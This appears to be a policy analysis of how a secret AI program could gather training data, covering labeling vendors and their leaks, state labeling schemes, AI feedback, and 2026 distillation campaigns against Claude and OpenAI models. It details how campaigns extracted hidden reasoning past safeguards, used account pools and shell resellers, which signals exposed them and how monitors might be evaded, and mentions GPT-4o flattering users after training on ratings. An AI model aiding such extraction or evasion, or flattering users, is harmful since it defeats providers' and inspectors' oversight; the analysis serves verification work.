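Labeling requires a modest number of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At 15 minutes each, that is a year's work for about 175 people. Expert rubrics take longer. A secret program might want them for 100,000 tasks, roughly as many as its budget would let it train on. If each rubric took ten hours, the program would need 500 specialists for a year. At $100 an hour, their work would cost $100 million, less than 1 percent of what the program's chips might cost.

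### The market for human data

A handful of companies recruit most of the people who do this work for American developers.

| Company | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | about $1.5 billion a year (outside estimate) | end of 2024 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Turing | about $300 million a year (company's figure) | end of 2024 |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion a year, before paying contractors | 2026 |
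| Mercor | $614 million | first half of 2026 |

Scale's figure comes from Sacra's investor-research note *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, and Surge's comes from the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*. Handshake's comes from Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor's comes from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarizes in Chinese a financial document that the news outlet The Information obtained. The figures are for different dates and different quantities, so they can't be added up to give the size of the market.

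Mercor had more revenue in six months than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of the six-month total came from developers of general-purpose models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. It passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If they earn $100 an hour on average, their share for the half-year paid for about four million hours of work, equivalent to some 4,000 people working full time.

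Mercor claims a much larger network of more than five million experts. The figure comes from *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which Mercor's chief executive announced that investors had valued the company at $20 billion. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, so most of the five million have probably signed up but done little or no paid work.

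Annotation has moved from crowds to professionals because ordinary readers can no longer judge the models' answers. Mercor has offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150, while a video editor interviewed by Mint took a job paying up to $45. Pay in China is lower. According to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours. Professionals, including teachers, engineers and architects, show a model how they would do tasks such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profits.

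Chinese developers also buy from the American companies. The estimate that they spend half a billion dollars a year is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter also reports that Tencent had drawn up a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. If an agreement restricted AI research, monitors would learn more from one such request than from any sales total.

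### What leaked from Scale and Mercor

Annotation vendors know a great deal about their customers. According to Sacra, the material AI companies give them includes unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading rubrics and roadmaps. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, Scale's other customers had to consider who might see that material. Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, pulled back. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

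The same month, Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open Google Docs that Scale used to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some marked confidential. Google's instructions described where its chatbot Bard did badly, including on complex questions. Meta's included recordings of good and bad speech for a voice product. An xAI project called Xylophone had about 700 prompts meant to make its model better at conversation. Other files listed contractors' private email addresses. Scale had left the documents open for convenience, and it turned off public sharing after the report.

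In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, and used it to steal data from Mercor. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed the breach. It also reported unconfirmed claims that the attackers had obtained datasets and details of secret projects belonging to Mercor's customers. The Next Web (2026) says the breach may have exposed how customers choose data, instruct labelers and plan training.

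How much of this happened is still unclear. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* treats the hackers' claim to have stolen more than four terabytes of data as unverified. It confirms only that attackers hit Mercor, that Mercor contained the breach, and that at least one large customer paused work. That customer was Meta, which had still not resumed in July. Coverage of the pause named one of its projects, Chordus. LLMBase, a weak secondary source, describes Chordus as teaching models to check their answers against several internet sources.

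Scale's leaked documents showed what named companies were trying to improve, which is close to what a monitor would want to know about a secret program. Very little about any customer's training has been publicly confirmed from the Mercor breach, although the thieves may know far more.

Mercor also kept records of its workers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions over exposed data, including biometrics and computer screenshots. Mint reports that contractors must install time-tracking software, partly because some had used AI to write the critiques they were paid for. An inspector with access to such records could reconstruct who worked on a project, when, and what was on their screens. Contractors who paste the secret model's answers into a chatbot would leave another trace, since a foreign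 AI company might then hold that text.

All these vendors serve several rival companies and recruit in public. A secret program could do neither, so the commercial leaks are weak evidence of how long a closed operation would stay secret.

### Closed labeling by governments

The US government already uses workers with security clearances to label data. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, asked for bids on Sequoia, a labeling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. NGA (2024) announced it in a press release but posted the full request on a classified website. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up, won the contract a year later. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) says the work supports Maven, the military program that uses AI to find objects in surveillance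 images. According to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*, the agency calls Sequoia the largest labeling project the US government has undertaken.

Enabled Intelligence's job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* requires US citizenship and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The company says it has a secure facility on site and an all-American staff. It has still hired quickly. Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* reports that the company had more than 130 employees, doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November.

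The Sequoia contract is evidence that a state can keep the content of data labeling secret. The public knows that the contract exists, what it could cost and who won it, because the agency held a competition and the winner recruited openly. A government hiding a violation would not hold a competition or issue a press release, and it could use specialists who already hold clearances, such as weapons scientists and military doctors.

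The work is also easier than what a frontier language model needs. A trained worker can learn to outline an aircraft in a satellite image, but only someone who understands AI research can judge a proposed experiment. Sequoia's ceiling is about $100 million a year, the same as the cost of the 500 specialists above, but an aircraft-labeling program of that size doesn't show that a government could find and clear 500 suitable researchers.

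China's system is open but much larger. A December 2024 policy from four central government bodies, translated as NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), supports designated labeling bases and encourages government departments to work with companies on labeling for official language models. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that about 140,000 people work on labeling in seven pilot cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, and have labeled more than 119 petabytes of data. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports plans to bring the total to 39 cities.

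That is about 850 gigabytes per worker, so most of the data must be video, images and sensor readings, as in the national datasets, and software must do much of the labeling. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, itself describes American vendors as strong in expert-level data and Chinese vendors as strong in large-scale basic annotation.

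China's National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), a draft policy from April, proposes a system to certify and register experts and bring them into reinforcement learning. The register would give the state a list of experts to call on.

The bases would also hide a secret program among lawful ones. By the end of 2025, the seven cities had supported the development of 260 models (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*).

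Insiders are the larger danger to the program, and how much they could reveal depends on their job. People who write exam problems or rubrics need not see the model at all, but people who compare its answers see what it can do. An expert who graded research plans better than any lawful model's would realize that an unlawful model had written them. Preference labels on the program's strongest outputs are therefore the most revealing human data it could commission, even though each label is cheap.

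### Whether models can do the judging

If models could replace human annotators, the program would have fewer potential informants. Researchers have tried this since 2022, when Anthropic trained a model to be harmless by having another model judge answers against written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one model on preference labels from people and another on labels from a language model, then asked people to compare the results. On summaries, evaluators preferred the two methods equally often. On helpful dialogue, they preferred the AI-feedback model to the starting model 63 percent of the time, and the human-feedback model 64 percent of the time. On harmlessness, they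 rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76 percent for the human-feedback model. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. AI feedback also improved on the starting model when the model providing the labels was no larger than the one being trained, which matters to a program with no stronger model to use.

But almost anyone can tell a good summary from a bad one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, covers medicine and science, where answers are harder to judge. A model wrote a rubric for each question, and a grading model used it to score attempts. Training on these scores produced results more than a quarter higher on a test of medical conversations than training on a grading model's overall rating of each answer. The first model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the process still used outside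 knowledge.

Human labels also add measurable value to ordinary preference data. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Ai2, collected 10,000 comparisons labeled by both people and models. Reward models trained on a well-chosen mixture of the two did 7 to 13 percent better on a standard test than those trained on either alone. Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern.

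A program can download much of this human judgment. Nvidia's HelpSteer3, released in 2025, contains more than 40,000 human preference samples covering general requests, science, code and many languages. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer. The best earlier result was about 10 points lower, but the earlier systems used different models and methods, so the whole gain can't be credited to the labels. The dataset is small enough to copy in minutes, and its license allows commercial use.

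OpenAI's HealthBench is an example of how quickly experts' advantage over models can shrink. Physicians who could read answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models wrote better ones, but they could not improve on answers from its April 2025 models. Physicians still decided what a good answer had to contain, and in 2025, 262 of them wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 medical conversations.

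These experiments used models one to three years old, and newer models are probably better judges. But the companies that own the best models are spending more on human experts than ever, which is the strongest evidence that models' judgments can't yet fully replace human ones. Some of that money pays for tests of finished models, and some for the simulated workplaces that Mercor and others now build.

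A secret program trying only to catch up with the frontier could probably manage with open preference data, AI feedback and a small staff. To pass the frontier, it would need people who can judge work that no lawful model can yet do. For AI research, there may be few such people outside AI companies.

### Feedback from users

Users of a public chatbot produce a kind of data that no vendor sells. Their requests show what they want, and they react to answers by rating them, rewriting them or giving up.

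Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said in September 2025 that it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, based on whether users accepted its suggestions. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Training on user ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

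A secret program has no public users to generate chat logs. It can download old conversations, such as the million ChatGPT exchanges in Ai2's WildChat, which show what people ask, but most of the replies come from outdated models. Domestic companies could supply newer logs. *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), a report by the USCC, a US congressional commission, describes how Beijing curbed private companies' freedom to collect and use data without state oversight, then began extracting value from data nationwide. The National Data Administration's draft calls for full use of the interaction data that deployed models generate. A Chinese company that shared chat logs with a state body would therefore appear to be following policy.

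A transfer of chat logs could leave a record. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China's new dataset platform will pool data from government agencies for training, and that state-approved exchanges will let the government audit and track data flows. Inspectors with a right to see the audit records could look for large transfers, although a company could hand over a copy outside the system.

User logs from a domestic company would help the program match lawful models more than exceed them, because they record reactions only to the company's own model. Once the hidden model gives better answers than that model, the logs contain no judgments of answers as good as its own. The program could collect such judgments by serving the hidden model to the company's customers, but that would expose a forbidden model's work to the public and take up hidden chips.

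How much this hurts the program depends on what it wants to build. Millions of requests for recipes and homework help would do little for a model meant to do AI research, and the best judges of that work are the program's own researchers. If 1,000 of them each accepted or rejected 100 suggestions a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 25 million reactions a year. Cursor's model receives that many requests in an hour and a half, but the researchers' reactions would all concern AI research and would stay in the building.

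## Output harvesting: the campaigns against Claude and other US models

American companies sell access to their models in most of the world, but Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of covertly collecting US models' answers and training on them. The accused companies are the nearest public parallel to a secret program because they hid their collection from foreign companies that wanted to stop it, although there is no agreement for them to break.

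### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) had 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had 150,000.

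OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models in bulk. Google's threat-intelligence group reported that attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI.

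In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports the letter's figures of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has much larger numbers. The last column of the table is calculated from them.

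| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. The periods differ too much for the totals to be a good basis for ranking. DeepSeek's total is much smaller than Alibaba's, but DeepSeek was collecting at about half Alibaba's daily rate.

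The Alibaba totals in the June letter and the September report include some of the same exchanges. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the letter were spread evenly over time, about 23 million of them took place in May and early June. The other 128 million in the report would then have taken place in the eight weeks after June 5, at 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba more than tripled its collection after Anthropic had found it, or Anthropic later traced more of the existing traffic to Alibaba.

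Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory. It covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, as well as StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model line, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its strongest models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may know of something Anthropic missed, perhaps text that Moonshot got from someone else. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released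 that model's parameters for anyone to download.

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' private reasoning. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or accessing its users' stored conversations.

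### What the companies wanted

Anthropic says Claude's reasoning transcripts are the most valuable data for a distiller. Anthropic and OpenAI normally show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning, to keep the full transcripts from rivals.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) includes a small experiment comparing training with and without reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open-weight model, on the outputs of cheaper commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 0.8 percent before training and 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone. With reasoning included, it scored 52 to 55 percent, depending on which commercial model supplied the outputs. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 1 percent before training, 11 percent with answers alone and between 12 and 16 percent with reasoning.

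Reasoning helped enormously on easy problems but only slightly on hard ones. The starting scores are so close to zero that the student may not have been giving answers in the expected form, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to set out a solution. A 3-billion-parameter student is also a poor stand-in for the models Chinese companies train.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a test closer to the real case, in which OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained model on different records of a teacher model's work. The baseline copies trained only on what users can see, namely final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. Others trained on the exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better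 on cybersecurity tests, and they kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning when the models had more compute for answering. The article doesn't give the size of the gap, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting.

In its September report, Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained Claude's reasoning by bypassing controls meant to prevent it. It says Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7.

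The companies also used Claude for development work. DeepSeek had it grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to filter training data. Xiaomi had it rebuild software environments from records of programmers' sessions. Alibaba's staff used it to develop training environments and to research model architecture. Human specialists and engineers do these same jobs for American developers, and Claude did them at any hour without needing a security clearance. But Anthropic also learned something from each request about what the company was building.

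### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, so estimating the amount of text requires an assumption about the length of each exchange. An agent's reply may be a single command with a line of explanation, perhaps 500 tokens in all. A full solution to a hard problem is much longer. The 804,745 supervised examples that DeepSeek used for R1 averaged about 5,300 tokens. A range of 500 to 5,000 tokens per exchange therefore seems reasonable.

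| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges (February report) | 0.08 to 0.75 billion |
| R1's supervised examples | 4.3 billion |
| All 16 million exchanges (February report) | 8 to 80 billion |
| All 190 million exchanges (September report) | 95 to 950 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining | 33 trillion |

By this estimate, the five companies in the September report collected 22 to 220 times as much text as R1's supervised examples contain, but only 0.3 to 3 percent as much as a current pretraining corpus. Harvested text is plentiful enough to substitute for the worked examples that developers use in post-training, but not for the web pages they use in pretraining.

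The amount of useful text is probably below the top of the range. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so some text was counted twice. Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' questions and kept at least some of the replies. Alibaba's count may include ordinary engineering work.

Two other figures give a loose check. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, or around a thousand tokens per exchange if both words have their usual meanings. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from these networks. That is above the whole range, but it counts refused traffic and may include requests as well as replies. An agent usually resends its whole history at each step,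 so requests can be many times longer than replies.

At $25 per million tokens, 950 billion tokens of replies would cost about $24 million. Uren writes that Chinese users pay resellers as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, which would cut the bill to between $2.4 million and $7 million. Long requests would increase the cost, perhaps several times over, but a secret program with $12.5 billion worth of chips could easily afford it.

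### What gave the campaigns away

A single request rarely looks suspicious. In the example Anthropic published in February, the user asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, as any business customer might. The request stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Each company's traffic also had distinctive features. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests in identical patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace the activity to particular researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other AI companies saw the same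 actors on their own systems and confirmed some of the attributions.

The number of requests per account is a less reliable clue. At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 each, which few individuals could match. But Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day each, so Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to an organization instead of judging each one separately. The American agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

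Detection times varied widely. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the resulting model. OpenAI published its account nearly three months after the earliest activity it had found, although it may have noticed the campaign sooner. The agencies say DeepSeek's collection began in late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first public report.

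Detecting a campaign did not end it either. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool, where some accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case in the same report, a platform gave foreign virologists, some at military institutions, covert access to American models, and its operator returned within days of a ban.

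Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' questions to Claude without, as far as Anthropic could tell, informing them, so Anthropic saw material that the customers believed they were giving to a Chinese company. One request came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. Another contained working credentials for a Russian government database. A third contained the full specifications, organization and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI program.

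A monitor looking for a secret program would want to see a document of that third kind. Anthropic obtained one without inspection rights because someone had sent it to Claude. The company argues that AI providers now see activity that governments and international bodies can't. A review of 30 days of use linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

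### The trade in transcripts

A company can also get Claude's outputs without sending Claude anything. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries, such as apps and routing services, that gave people access to Claude and kept copies of the exchanges.

The trade grew out of demand from people who have no interest in distillation. Uren, drawing on a ChinaTalk investigation, says the customers of a gray market in American AI services include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China. Resellers known as transfer stations forward customers' requests and hide their origin. They can undercut the official price partly because they also sell the logs to model developers.

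In this arrangement, the organization that trains on the data never contacts Anthropic. Anthropic would see the reseller's accounts and a mixture of genuine questions from thousands of people. The usual signs of a campaign might be absent, because nobody designed the questions to extract a particular skill. Evidence of the sale would be in the vendor's files and payment records, to which monitors outside China would have little access.

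SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor its training runs, which probably explains how Anthropic learned about the purchase. If SenseTime had used its own model for this, Anthropic might never have found out.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect transcripts. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial.

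Bought transcripts are worse training data than the output of a designed campaign. They record whatever customers asked, including many repeated and trivial questions, and the buyer can't choose the topics or difficulty. Some may not come from the advertised model, since Uren reports that resellers sometimes charge for a frontier model but send the request to a cheaper one. Unless a reseller has obtained the hidden reasoning, its logs contain only the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see.

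### The defenses of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The claim is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which was 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

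KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, describes the measures. Anthropic has limited where Claude's reasoning can go, so that other accounts and older, less protected models can't read it. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also links signals across accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes within two hours of an operation starting. Since September 24 it has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

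The company says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate use. If that rate applies to each request, 100 million legitimate requests could produce up to 100,000 false flags, and the customer would have to pay for some of them.

OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. In its tests, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning that a model had produced earlier succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, Asianet Newsable reports that the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

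Nobody outside the companies has audited these figures, and the two companies measured different things. OpenAI measured how often its own simulated attacks worked, while Anthropic measured what real attackers took from its platform. Anthropic's measure may be the better test, but it would also fall if attackers moved to another provider. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Zhipu targeted Fable's cybersecurity skills, found the safeguards too strong, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which its staff judged to be less protected. Strong defenses at one company may therefore do little while another sells a comparable model with weaker ones.

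According to KultureGeek, Anthropic also concedes that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. The fall of 90 to 99 percent occurred among commercial companies using familiar methods. The system hasn't been tested against an adversary like an intelligence service helping a secret program.

Academic work supports the decision to focus on reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports tests of nine ways of changing a model's outputs to make them less useful for training. Most had almost no effect, even against simple distillation, and rewording the outputs without changing their meaning left their training value intact. Only removing the reasoning worked, but it cut the model's accuracy on mathematics from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Companies can avoid that loss by letting the model reason and hiding the reasoning from users, but this protection fails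 if the reasoning leaks.

The same result casts doubt on the recommendation in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. *DistillGuard* suggests that changes that preserve the meaning will achieve little. If the changes make the answers worse, customers whom the company suspects by mistake will get bad answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that Chinese companies already check data quality to find such countermeasures.

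Uren argued in July on the website Lawfare that no defense short of a ban would work, because the gray market has too much money and too many ordinary customers for the US government to dismantle it. Temporary US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had probably stopped Chinese distillation of them, but only by cutting off nearly everyone. The government had also planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

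The October measures address part of this. Uren was writing about access, and Anthropic now also protects the content of the replies. A gray market can keep selling Claude to students, but its logs lose much of their value if they don't include the reasoning. His argument about incentives still holds, because a company that fails today loses some accounts and can try again.

### How much distillation contributes

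The campaigns' size is better documented than their effect. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but measuring how much they contributed to a model would require training it with and without the harvested data, which only the accused companies could do. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, admits that the gain is difficult to measure from outside.

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. It also says its own research found that a student model can make large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies harvested, and can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects. Its threat report gives no figures for either finding.

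Anthropic has its own reasons for wanting people to believe this. It competes with cheap Chinese models and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions, because Chinese companies' progress looks like evidence that the restrictions have failed unless distillation is taken into account. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic, which now wants to protect its own outputs, paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

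Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is sceptical that harvesting is the main source of developers' ability. The February report attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers. He also cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distill one another's models, and that Musk's company xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's. Sokhansanj wants a government institute to measure how much distillation contributes before lawmakers create new rights over model outputs, which would mainly protect the leading American companies from competition.

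The September report weakens two parts of Sokhansanj's argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days are 80 times its February total, so it was no longer a light user. He also wrote that the legal case would be different if distillers were getting full private reasoning, and that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic now says several companies did get it. But exchanges in July can't explain how good DeepSeek's earlier models were, so his basic comparison still counts against the strongest version of the accusation.

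The accused companies have done little to settle the question. DeepSeek's published denial covers only the text it used to pretrain V3, and the Straits Times reports that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October claims.

The companies' behavior is some evidence that they value the data. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, and Alibaba kept collecting after Anthropic had banned thousands of its accounts. But at gray-market prices, even a modest gain would make the data worth taking. Published experiments on reasoning traces make some gain very likely, since DeepSeek substantially raised an open model's mathematics score by training it on R1's solutions. It is still unknown how much harvested text adds for a developer that already has a strong base model and runs its own reinforcement learning.

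On the available evidence, calling harvesting "the core" of the companies' strategy is an overstatement, but these campaigns are too large to describe as "what every AI company does." Harvesting probably helped the companies match the existing abilities of American models sooner. None of the evidence suggests it helped any of them surpass the models they were copying.

### What carries over to a secret program

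Alibaba wanted data for a commercial line of models with many uses. A secret program trying to catch up in only a few skills could manage with much less. At its peak rate, Alibaba's network would have taken about six and a half hours to collect 804,745 exchanges, the number of supervised examples DeepSeek used for R1. It would have collected 250,000 in two hours, roughly the time Anthropic sometimes needs to shut an operation down.

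If Anthropic could apply its best claimed reduction, 99 percent, to all 190 million exchanges in the September report, 1.9 million would remain, over twice the size of R1's set. At 90 percent, 19 million would remain. The calculation is crude because the measured fall was in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. But a defense that spoils a commercial company's data supply might still leave a smaller user with enough. The margin would be thinner for AI research, the skill that matters most, because the long agentic transcripts that teach it are harder to get than mathematics solutions.

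A secret program also has more to lose than Moonshot or Alibaba. Those companies lost accounts and received bad publicity, but the American government has so far hesitated to punish them further. A state caught training a forbidden model could lose the agreement that restrains its rivals. It would have to weigh that risk against the value of text that would, at best, help it match models that others already have.

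What a foreign company could learn from the program's requests depends on their content. A thousand mathematics questions would look like the traffic of any lawful Chinese developer, but requests to debug the program's own training code or judge its research plans would show Anthropic what kind of model someone was building and roughly how advanced it was. Alibaba's staff sent Anthropic this kind of material when they used Claude to develop training environments, as did SenseTime's staff when they used it to launch and monitor training runs. A classified project would have stricter rules, but one careless employee could still break them.

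A secret program would not publish some of the information that helped identify these companies, such as the staff profiles Anthropic matched to Moonshot's requests and the product schedule it matched to MiniMax's. Intelligence services have other ways to identify an organization, but a foreign AI company would first have to notice the traffic and tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some indicators with other AI companies, and Anthropic also shares them with the authorities.

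Monitors would also learn very little from another stream of fraudulent accounts as long as so many others are in use. Anthropic or the US agencies have accused at least eight Chinese companies of harvesting, and the gray market has thousands of private customers.

The program might not have to harvest anything itself, because lawful companies in its country already hold the text. At four bytes per token, all the text in the September estimate would take up at most 3.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The text would go out of date as foreign models improved, and MiniMax's haste to switch to a new Claude model suggests that developers think this happens quickly. The same companies could supply newer text for as long as they kept collecting it. Monitors using Anthropic's records would then find a commercial developer whose harvesting was already public knowledge, and only someone inside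 that developer would know that it had given the state a copy.

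## Synthetic data: open-weight models as teachers

A secret program can get model-written training data without sending a request to any foreign company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips. The OpenThoughts team made its public reasoning traces this way. Some developers also use synthetic data in pretraining, where the amounts are much larger.

### How Microsoft made Phi-4's corpus

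Microsoft Research has trained a series of small models largely on synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes one of them, Phi-1.5, which used roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like writing on 20,000 topics. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) describes Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that used about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, but the same method works with a downloaded model.

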